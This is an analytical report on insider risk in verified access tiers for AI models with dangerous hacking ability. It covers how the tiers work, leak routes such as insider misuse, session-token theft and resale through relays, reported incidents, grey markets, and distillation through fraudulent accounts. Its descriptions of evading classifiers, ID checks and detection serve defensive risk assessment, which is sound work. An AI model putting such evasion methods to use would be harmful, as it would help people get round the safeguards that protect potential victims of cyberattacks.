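# Insider threats within verified access tiers for dangerous AI capabilities

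## What is a verified access tier, and who is an insider in it?

A verified access tier is a level of service at which an AI company lets users whose identity and purpose it has checked use capabilities that it withholds from the general public. The large programmes date from 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began a pilot for computer security work in February. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, followed in April, when it gave a first group of companies a model that it was holding back from release. Both companies now run standing programmes with published entry requirements. The company that runs the model and grants access is the provider, and a firm, agency or laboratory that it admits is a recipient organisation.

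Vetting reduces the number of people who can misuse a dangerous capability, but some risk remains. An employee of an admitted firm may turn dishonest, a thief may steal an employee's login, or someone at the firm may resell its access. OpenAI tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access*, the form for joining its programme, that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The risk that remains after vetting and every other control is called residual risk.

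### Why one model comes in two versions

Hacking ability is hard to restrict by subject because attackers and defenders make much the same requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which might come from a developer who plans to patch them or a criminal who plans to break in. A provider that judges requests by their wording alone must either refuse much honest work or help some attackers. OpenAI responded by also checking who is asking.

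Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to anyone but limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted customers. The two are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. They differ in their safeguards, chiefly the safeguard classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block those they rate as dangerous.

Anthropic explained the mechanism in June 2026, when it launched the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 as involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, with the classifiers set to block and nobody trying to get round them, Fable 5 made no progress. Anthropic considered Mythos 5, with the cyber classifiers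 lifted, the most capable hacking model in the world. Outside those areas, Fable and Mythos are nearly identical. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered.

The restricted product is therefore the public one with some settings changed for a particular account. Anyone who can act through that account can use the restricted product, even if the provider doesn't know who they are.

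OpenAI changes settings too, but it also trains separate models for its upper tier. It launched two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August 2026. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes results from an internal OpenAI test of how often each model completes requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits (code that uses a software flaw to do what the software's owner did not allow). The public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests, and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was available only with Red access, completed 95.0%.

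On those figures nearly all the danger sits in the upper tier. I would not lean on them too hard, though.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. Under the standard limit of 300 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than the specialised model. A model that refuses 98% of one set of prompts can evidently still do serious attack work when the task is presented differently, so attackers have reason to steal Blue accounts too.

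### The programmes in December 2026

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers in the company's scheme for security work. OpenAI's scheme has two tiers, and the company publishes a list of what each one unlocks on each model. In the table, a seat is one named person's place in a tier, and penetration testing is a simulated attack that a system's owner has commissioned.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it unlocks | Seats |
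|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | No default limit |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | Up to 75 |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only, after a review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 |
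| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some general models | Administrators choose the users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations only, apart from a few exceptions | Penetration testing and vulnerability research, with specialised cyber models | Administrators choose the users |

Every tier of Anthropic's programme includes Mythos 5.2, even the one open to individuals, and the tier determines how far the safeguards relax. At OpenAI, Red membership alone does not give access to the company's newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the model went first to a limited number of Red customers, with extra identity and account checks. OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard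 safeguards for Blue members and relax them only for Red members.

For biology, Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Membership of the cyber programme leaves the biology safeguards in place.

Anthropic vets the organisation and relies on it to vet most of its own people, which matters a good deal for insider risk. An organisation applies once, and Anthropic checks its legal identity and the person who files the application. For the Red Team tier, Anthropic also wants evidence of real testing work, such as a professional accreditation or a redacted report. After approval, an administrator at the organisation assigns seats and can add colleagues without a new application, although in the two upper tiers only members of the team named in the application qualify. On Anthropic's Team plan, which includes only Defense Access, the relaxed safeguards apply to every user in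 the organisation.

Anthropic considers what might happen to access after granting it. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning an organisation away, including the risk that capabilities "could be diverted" and the risk that someone could compel access. Diversion, a term from export control, means moving a controlled good or capability from an approved user or use to an unapproved one. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because such firms are more likely to pass capabilities on or repurpose them.

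The programmes grew quickly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first release of a Mythos model, began on April 7, 2026, with Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among the firms admitted. It started with roughly 50 partners. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more from over 15 countries, which brought the total to around 200. Anthropic had picked these organisations for the importance of their software, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October, with *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic instead opened all three tiers to applications, and it now aims to decide on a Defense application within two days.

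OpenAI has moved in the same direction, committing $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Neither company regards the present size of its access tier as final. Anthropic wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

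Counts of organisations also understate how many people have access. Anthropic is moving the Glasswing members into its Specialized tier. If 200 organisations each filled 25 seats there, about 5,000 people would hold the least restricted access the company sells. The same number of organisations in the Red Team tier could give 15,000 people access.

### Who counts as an insider

Official definitions of an insider differ. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what personnel security can teach people who work with AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays trust by using access legitimately given by an organisation to behave in potentially harmful ways. They note that the British government's authority on personnel security used a similar definition until 2023, then adopted a much wider one that covers anyone who has or once had authorised access or knowledge. Under the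 wider definition, every user of a verified access tier is an insider, so the number of insiders is not a measure of danger.

The narrower sense of "insider" is the useful one for estimating risk. It means a person who misuses legitimately granted access, regardless of motive, whether they work for the recipient organisation, one of its contractors or the provider. A tester who sells exploits for money and a tester who writes them because a foreign intelligence service has threatened a relative are both insiders. Martin and Mercer regard insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside group as having the greatest potential for harm, which is a reason to take coercion and recruitment as seriously as greed.

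### Three routes out of one firm

Capabilities can leave a verified access tier in three ways. In insider misuse, an approved person uses the model for an unapproved purpose. In credential theft, an outsider uses an approved person's account without their agreement. In resale, an outsider pays an approved person for the use of their account.

A credential is anything that proves to a system that a user may enter, such as a password. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify its account. A session token is a similar string that a service issues to a browser or app after login, so that the user doesn't have to log in again with every click. A thief who copies a live token can often get in without the password or the second login step.

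Marlow Testing, an invented penetration-testing firm, has 30 seats in a tier for offensive security work. Clients pay the firm to break into their networks, and its testers spend their days asking a model for exploits.

One of the testers has debts, and a criminal group offers to clear them in exchange for a way into a hospital chain. The tester logs in as usual, from the office, on a company laptop, and asks for a working exploit against a particular brand of remote-access gateway. The week before, the same tester made a very similar request for a client. The two sessions look alike to the provider. Marlow's contracts would show that no client authorised the second target, but the provider does not have them. The logs would look the same if the group had used threats instead of money.

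Now suppose that the testers are all honest, but malware on one laptop copies a session token. Requests start to arrive under that tester's name from an unfamiliar network, perhaps at three in the morning or while the real tester is also working. The location, hours and style of the requests may all change at once, which gives the provider a chance to detect the theft. A careful thief can hide most of these changes by sending the traffic through the infected laptop. Even then, the tester might notice an unfamiliar session in the account history and would have every reason to report it.

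In the third case, a Marlow director connects one seat to a relay and rents it to strangers over a messaging app. To the provider, this looks like one named person working round the clock, in several languages, on unrelated targets. The pattern is obvious if the director has fifty customers, but with only two it might pass for a busy month. The director is also the person the provider would call about the odd traffic, and may give a plausible explanation.

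Resale is harder to police than it sounds because security firms legitimately do work for other people. OpenAI forbids members to resell or relay Daybreak access, but it runs a partner programme for firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) specifies that a partner's access to the models does not pass to its customers. Anthropic has a similar rule. It can approve a managed service, in which the firm's own staff run the model and the customer receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed. Once it has that approval, Marlow may sell a client a report that it wrote with the model's help, but it may not let the client prompt the model.

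### What can be taken

A leak can carry away the use of a model, its outputs or its weights, and these behave very differently once they are out.

Use means the ability to send the model requests, and it lasts as long as the account works. Members of the cyber tiers reach the models through accounts, programming interfaces and cloud platforms, while the models stay on servers that the members do not control. The provider can therefore end a member's use without the member's cooperation. Anthropic did this in 2026, when it suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a US export control directive and later restored it.

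Outputs are what the model has already produced, and in a cyber tier the dangerous ones are exploits and lists of unfixed flaws. A flaw that the software's maker does not know of or has not yet fixed is called a zero-day, as is an exploit that depends on one. Anthropic reported that the first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about two months, and that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the slow part of the work. OpenAI said in August that it had found over 400 flaws in the kernel of one popular operating system and was still working to get them fixed. Until the flaws are fixed, such a list is worth stealing because a thief can use it without access to the model. Closing the account does not recover a stolen list, and the flaws on it remain exploitable on each machine until its owner installs the patches.

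Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can steer the model, while a customer who receives only a patch or a security alert has far less to work with. The argument is persuasive for customers of a finished product but less reassuring about tier members, whose outputs include the exploits themselves.

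A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, where no classifier blocks requests and the provider has no account to close. Users of an open-weight model can do this from the start, because its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Tier members can normally only use the model and keep its outputs. An insider at Marlow Testing could not copy Mythos's weights, but an insider at the provider with the right permissions conceivably could.

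### How to measure what remains

Martin and Mercer define a security risk as the amount of harm likely to arise if no further action is taken. Residual risk applies the same idea to a tier after the provider has done its vetting and switched on its other controls. It has three factors:

residual risk = leaks per year × days each leak lasts × harm per day

Suppose a tier has one leak every two years, each leak lasts 20 days, and an intruder causes $50,000 of damage a day. The residual risk is 0.5 × 20 × $50,000, or $500,000 a year. A provider can halve it by admitting people who are more trustworthy, by catching each leak in 10 days instead of 20, or by limiting what an account can do in a day. The damage figure should include only harm beyond what the same intruder could have done with a public model.

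How long a leak lasts depends on what leaked. Leaked access to a model ends when the provider closes the account. A leaked exploit remains usable until the software's users have installed a patch, which may be months after the account is closed. A leak of model weights has no natural end, so any estimate of the harm depends on the period it covers.

The formula also underestimates harm if one multiplies averages, because longer leaks tend to be worse. A skilled spy stays hidden longer than a careless reseller and does more damage each day. Imagine ten leaks. Nine last a day and do one unit of harm each, and the tenth lasts 100 days and does ten units a day. The average length is 10.9 days and the average daily harm is 1.9 units, so multiplying them gives about 21 units per leak. The true average is about 101. Nearly all of that harm comes from the one long leak, so a record containing only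 leaks that were caught quickly can make a tier look several times safer than it is.

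## What has already leaked from restricted AI access?

Unapproved users reportedly got into Anthropic's first Mythos programme on April 7, 2026, the day the company announced it. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. This is the best-documented leak from a restricted AI programme, but much of the public account traces back to a single unnamed person.

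### The Mythos Preview incident

Bloomberg had that person's account and some documents. SiliconANGLE (2026) described the supporting evidence as screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is stronger evidence, because a working session with a model that only a few dozen companies are supposed to have is much harder to fake than a screenshot.

The group seems to have needed no advanced hacking. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that one member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic with some existing access, and that the group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had earlier obtained those details from Mercor, an AI training start-up. *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (IANS, 2026), a briefing for security professionals, adds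 that the group used internet search tools common among security researchers, and describes the techniques as ordinary and well known.

Anthropic's spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's environment, and said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond that vendor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The contractor's role, the guess, the Mercor details and the group's intentions all rest on Bloomberg's reporting. Jungco wrote in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the investigation was still open, the full scope of the access was unclear and the vendor had not been identified.

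According to Bloomberg, the leak came through a supplier to Anthropic. None of Anthropic's chosen partner companies appears to have leaked anything, so stricter vetting of them would not have prevented it. David Lindner, head of information security at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That may well be true of large programmes, but it doesn't explain this leak, which went through a contractor on the first day. Lindner also argued that if a random online forum had reached the model, China must already have it. But the forum wasn't random if one of its members worked for Anthropic as a contractor.

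The claim that the group did no harm warrants more caution than the rest. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes. But whoever gave the live demonstration had access to the model, so they had a reason to describe the use as innocent. Outsiders don't have a log of the group's requests, which would settle the question.

By April 21 the leak had lasted 14 days, and according to Quiroz-Gutierrez the group still had access. Anthropic's statement mentions only "a report", so it is unclear whether the company had noticed the intruders before a journalist asked about them. If it had not, the leak might have lasted much longer without the journalist's inquiry.

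An earlier security lapse had exposed details about Mythos in a publicly accessible database, which is how *Fortune*, the magazine Quiroz-Gutierrez writes for, learned that the model existed. That leak revealed a description of the model, whereas the forum group could send it requests.

### The market in ordinary accounts

A much bigger trade deals in ordinary AI accounts, which require no vetting of the user's purpose. Okta, which sells login systems, studied this trade in *Free tokens for sale* (2026). Some buyers want to save money or hide their identity. Others live in China, where the best US models are officially unavailable. Sellers discount subscriptions by 70–90%. Okta found more than half a dozen services advertising on underground forums and messaging platforms, and it considers these a fraction of the total.

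Kirk (2026) explains in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that some sellers steal accounts by using malicious software to copy session tokens and API keys from victims' computers. Kirk's team at Okta examined one collection of stolen data that appeared on the messaging app Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. It contained thousands of working session tokens for major technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys.

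Those thousands of tokens do not amount to thousands of stolen AI accounts, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon each use one login for many services, and some of the tokens may belong to people who have never used the company's AI models. Okta also sells protection against this kind of theft, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise the threat. Even so, one software architect was billed $25,000 for unauthorised use, and one organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud.

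Other sellers open new accounts under false pretences to collect the promotional credits that cloud companies give new customers, then pass many buyers' requests through those accounts. One such service said it charged 5–15% of the official price. Its operators accidentally exposed a count of 881 users, 872 of them active. A second service had fewer than 1,000 users.

Okta also recorded more than 105,000 attempts, probably by bots, to sign up with an AI video company. Its two reports disagree about how long this took. *Free tokens for sale* dates the attempts from June 2023 to July 2026, or about 90 a day. Kirk gives a single month in 2026, or about 3,500 a day. Kirk's version is more likely, because changing one digit in the other report's start date, from 2023 to 2026, would make the two agree.

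The Chinese-language trade appears to be much larger than the English-language one. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* summarises an investigation by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, into the relay services that Chinese developers call "transfer stations". A transfer station receives a developer's requests, forwards them to the AI company through accounts that look legitimate, and returns the answers. Claude costs as little as 10% of the official price through these stations. They operate openly on shopping and messaging platforms, and most people in the business handle only one or two links of the supply chain.

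Qian's most worrying finding for vetted access is that when Anthropic began asking some users for photo ID and a live selfie, suppliers recruited people in lower-income countries to complete the checks in person. The documents and the face are genuine, but somebody else then uses the account. A verified access tier also checks an organisation and its work, but no check carried out at admission can establish who will be using the account a month later.

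According to Tom's Hardware, Qian's research suggests that each new control has created a matching market in evasion and has not reduced unauthorised access overall. The claim about evasion markets is well supported, but the claim about overall access is harder to establish. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, cautions that Qian's report relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Interviews can reveal workarounds but cannot measure how many would-be buyers gave up.

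Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, audited 17 relay services and found that many buyers don't get the model they paid for. A model sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with nearly 84% for the same model bought from Google. Press accounts of the audit don't report what share of sales involves a cheaper model. Advertisements for restricted models are poor evidence of a leak, because the seller may have relabelled a public model.

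The operators can also record everything that passes through their servers. Several Chinese developers told Qian that cheap access mostly serves to attract customers, and that the real business is selling the logs as training data for other models. Such logging would make resale considerably more harmful in a tier for offensive security work, because a relay that carried a penetration tester's requests would collect the tester's exploits, the list of unfixed flaws and perhaps the client's source code.

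### Fake accounts for copying models

Some organisations use fraudulent accounts to copy a model's abilities. They collect its answers in bulk and train another model to imitate them, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

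That works out at roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a keen programmer might reach through ordinary use. Spreading the work so thinly was apparently deliberate. VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* reports that Anthropic found some networks used large clusters of fake accounts to disguise their traffic.

The figures are Anthropic's own and cover only what it detected. Some critics accused the company of hypocrisy, since AI developers routinely train on other people's copyrighted work, and others suspected it of wanting tighter US rules for its Chinese competitors. These are fair points about motive, but they are not evidence about whether the accounts existed. In an April memo, the White House treated industrial-scale distillation as a threat from adversaries.

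A distilled model is an imperfect substitute for stolen weights, but like them it remains usable after the provider closes the fraudulent accounts.

Copying on the February scale would be hard to hide in a vetted tier. Anthropic allows a firm at most 75 seats in its Red Team tier, so producing 16 million exchanges would take more than 210,000 per seat. That would probably stand out even at a firm whose testers run automated agents all day. Someone copying only a narrow skill, such as writing exploits for one type of software, might need far fewer exchanges.

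### Does the trade reach the vetted tiers?

The services that Okta described in July sold several versions of Claude Opus, one of Claude Sonnet and an OpenAI coding model. They did not list Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched for vetted customers the month before. Okta looked at only a few services, all discount retailers, and a person selling scarce access would want a high price and a few discreet customers. The absence of Mythos 5 is therefore weak evidence that nobody was selling it.

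A better reason to think that the tiers are partly protected is that much of the cheap supply depends on registering accounts in bulk and using up free credits. That does not work on a programme that vets each applicant.

Malware can also steal a vetted user's access, because it copies whatever tokens it finds on an infected computer. A thief could hold a working login to a tier without realising it, but sorting the stolen tokens might not take long. In the collection that Kirk's team examined, nearly 18% of one common type of token contained readable personal details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses, and a work email address often reveals the employer. Kirk adds that investigators have more trouble tracing attacks to their source when criminals launch them from a stolen AI account. In a vetted tier, investigators would first suspect the approved user.

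A June 2026 report, if true, describes a direct case of resale of access from a vetted group. According to VPNCentral, a model identifier, claude-oceanus-v1-p, appeared in third-party reports and social media posts. The site TestingCatalog claimed in a post that the model had become available to red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Another site, Cyber Security News, reported that unauthorised relays were selling access at a premium and that Anthropic had paused wider red-team access. Anthropic has not announced such a model or confirmed the resale or the pause.

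VPNCentral seems right to treat the details as allegations, and the episode should not count as a confirmed leak. Parts of the story are plausible. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in the same month, so it very likely had an unreleased model in testing at the time, and the high price fits a scarce product better than the usual 90% discount does. But a fraudster could easily list an impressive name and would also charge a premium. The CISPA audit found that sellers mislabel models, so the name alone is weak evidence. If confirmed, the leak would be more troubling for vetting than the Mythos Preview incident was, because the reseller would probably be a tester Anthropic had approved.

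Criminals who want access to a particular company can also try to recruit one of its employees. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins* reports that Intel 471, a firm that monitors cybercrime, counted 41 posts about insiders on underground forums in 2025. In 19 posts the writer was looking for an insider, and in 14 the writer claimed to have one already. The remaining eight offered insider access or data, or came from people who said they were insiders.

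Intel 471 thinks the true volume is probably higher because much of this recruitment happens in private. Some of the posts may also be false, since the people writing them are criminals with something to sell. In April 2026, one seller advertised an auction of administrator access to a company's systems, along with an insider available around the clock to verify logins and watch for alerts. A second login step relies on the employee who receives the prompt to refuse it, so it does little good if that employee is working for the thief.

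The examples that Help Net Security describes involve customer records, restaurant payment systems and social media accounts, which criminals already know how to turn into money. None involves an AI access tier. Access to a model that writes exploits would interest fewer buyers, although some of them could pay more.

Intel 471 also uses "insider" more broadly than Martin and Mercer do. It includes careless employees who reuse passwords and employees tricked by outsiders, and it considers the careless ones the greatest risk to cloud services. In a verified access tier, these are mostly cases of credential theft from honest users. The firm also warns that employees accumulate permissions over the years and that employers rarely review them. This applies directly to access tiers, where a tester who needed access for one contract may still have it long after moving to other work.

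### Insiders at the AI companies

An AI company's own staff can reach things that no tier member can. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI discovered a recording device behind a television in a conference room at its San Francisco headquarters. It then installed a camera, which according to the FBI recorded an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, going in and checking behind the television. FBI agents arrested him on October 9. The criminal complaint, described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), alleges that he had been near the room about six times in September without authority to enter it.

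OpenAI's security staff found a recording device in an office room two days after someone planted it, according to the Justice Department's account in Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026). Executives used the room to discuss unreleased products, research and strategy. Investigators also allege that an unattended bag belonging to Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, held a second, identical device. OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

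Alfozan's alleged motive is much less certain than the recording device. Prosecutors charged the engineer with intercepting private conversations or trying to, which carries up to five years in prison. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk in October, after prosecutors pointed to frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. On November 24 Tse allowed release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

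The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC. The day after the ruling, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as December 3. So far the case concerns an alleged attempt to record executives, and the theory that a foreign state was behind it remains unproven.

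Leaked conversations can be a risk even when the weights are apparently safe. In the Mythos Preview incident, the outsiders reportedly got in partly by using mundane facts about Anthropic's past practices. Someone listening to executives discuss an unreleased model could learn more useful facts than those.

A federal grand jury charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The department alleged at the time that Ding took more than 500 confidential files containing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two companies based in China.

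In a separate case, a grand jury indicted three Silicon Valley engineers for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* alleges that they moved confidential data to unauthorised locations, including Iran. Insiders sometimes work together, as alleged here, which weakens any control that relies on one colleague noticing another's misconduct.

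These prosecutions show that large AI companies have an insider problem of their own, and that any estimate of residual risk should include the provider's staff. None of them concerns a customer who misused a verified access tier. Prosecutions are also a narrow sample, because a case reaches court only if the company notices something, tells the authorities and can help to prove it. An employee who resigns quietly after an internal inquiry leaves no public trace.

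### What so short a record can show

In one case, a contractor's access, combined with old leaked information, was reportedly enough to reach a restricted model on its first day. The few known cases can show that such leaks are possible, but not how often they happen, partly because each came to light only when someone drew attention to themselves or was unlucky.

The Mythos Preview leak became public after a person spoke to a reporter. The victims Kirk describes noticed enormous bills, and the discount services had to advertise to find customers. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts at Anthropic produced millions of exchanges that the company could analyse. Someone who quietly used one vetted account to obtain one exploit might leave no such signs. The bill would barely change, and to detect the misuse, the account's owner would have to notice a session that looked much like their own work.

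Providers also have reasons to keep quiet about the leaks they do find. An announcement may warn an intruder who is still under investigation, or alarm customers or regulators. The public learned about the forum group from Bloomberg, and Anthropic's comments were responses to that report.

Public reports can greatly undercount leaks. Suppose that each leak has a one in ten chance of becoming public, independently of the others. That figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. If ten leaks occur, there is a 35% chance that the public hears of none and a 39% chance that it hears of exactly one. At that rate, a year with a single reported leak could easily have contained ten.

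The programmes are changing too quickly for their first months to be a reliable guide. Anthropic opened all its tiers to applications only in October, so anyone who got access by applying has had it for about two months. That is not long for someone to fall into debt, develop a grudge or be approached by a recruiter.

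## How well does a security clearance predict who will leak?

A security clearance is a government's decision to trust a person with classified information. Millions of people hold US clearances, and the public record of Americans who spied goes back to 1947, so clearances offer a much longer test of vetting than AI access tiers do. Investigators have caught very few cleared people betraying that trust. It is much harder to establish whether vetting is the reason, and none of the checks can reliably identify the few people who will leak.

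### How the US clears a person

The clearance process has three main phases, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. First, an agency collects information from the applicant (initiation). Investigators then look into the applicant's background. Finally, officials decide whether to grant the clearance (adjudication). An agency can skip most of this if another agency has already cleared the person.

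The officials who decide on clearances follow common guidelines on what counts as a security concern, such as drug use. They evidently consider whether applicants are honest about their drug use as well as the use itself. The recruitment site ClearanceJobs reviewed appeals from 2025 and found that denials over drugs usually involved people who had failed to disclose their use, or who said they would continue because their state allowed it.

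A contractor's employee now waits 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication, according to ClearanceJobs. A Secret clearance, the level below, takes 197 days. About 80% of people who go through federal vetting start work sooner, on a preliminary decision based on clean forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform. That figure is based on data from only around half of agencies and includes jobs that don't need a clearance.

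Until recently, the government reinvestigated clearance holders at fixed intervals, every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret, according to Vergun in *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. Someone who ran into trouble a month after a review could go nearly the whole interval before the next one. If trouble is equally likely to start at any time, the average wait was two and a half years for Top Secret and five for Secret.

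Continuous vetting is meant to shorten that wait. Computers regularly check public and government records, and an alert, such as one about a crime, prompts further investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most federal background investigations, stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Agencies scheduled 7,716 of them in the first quarter of 2025 and 73 in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. Contractor staff must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years, under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026).

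The new system is incomplete. The Performance Accountability Council reports that 78% of the vetted workforce is enrolled, and it rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are late. The number of alerts waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, which limits the benefit of faster alerts. Automated checks also find only what is recorded, which includes an arrest but probably not a new friendship with a foreign intelligence officer.

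### How many people the government turns down

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the clearance system, counted 4,243,937 people who were eligible for access to classified information on October 1, 2019, of whom 2,949,756 had access (*Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, 2020). The Government Accountability Office gives a larger figure of about 5.4 million for October 2022, but it includes people who are eligible for sensitive jobs without necessarily needing classified information.

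Agencies deny clearances at widely varying rates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015) reports that in fiscal 2014 the National Security Agency (NSA) denied 9.2% of clearances and the CIA 6.5%, while the FBI denied 0.1%. A year later the NSA's rate had fallen to 6.1% and the CIA's had risen to 8.5%, according to *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, an article on a job site's blog. The seven agencies covered revoked between 0.1% and 2.3% of clearances, most of them less than 1%.

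The NSA's denial rate was about ninety times the FBI's, but this gap is not a reliable measure of how strict they were, because ODNI warned that agencies report denials differently. An agency that turns weak applicants away before a formal decision, for instance, might record hardly any denials. Denial rates are also based on first applications and revocation rates on later reviews, and ODNI did not publish the number of either. The figures for the seven agencies exclude the military services and nearly all contractors, who make up much of the cleared population.

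Later figures are no more useful. ODNI withheld the denial and revocation percentages from the released version of its 2019 report. GAO examined other clearance data, including processing times, from seven agencies for 2024 and found more than 60% of it unreliable.

Even with perfect data on refusal rates, we could not tell how many leaks the system had prevented, because most people an agency turns down over drugs or dishonesty would presumably never have sold a secret.

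### The Americans who spied

The best public data on people who betrayed secrets come from PERSEREC, a research centre the Defense Department set up after the FBI caught John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses PERSEREC's records of 209 people. They include people who tried to spy and failed, and some who were never convicted despite clear evidence against them.

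The table groups them by when they began. "Divided loyalties" means that the person put another country or cause before the United States.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| Held a clearance at the start | 51 | 50 | 37 | 138 |
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 | 120 |
| Main motive: money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
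| Stopped before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 |

About two-thirds of these people, 138 in all, held a clearance when they began, but that share understates how much the cases depended on cleared people. Of the 62 who had no clearance then, 12 used secrets from an earlier job, either from memory or from papers they had kept. Another 22 worked with an accomplice who had access or once had it. Adding these two groups to the 138 gives 172 people, or 82% of the total.

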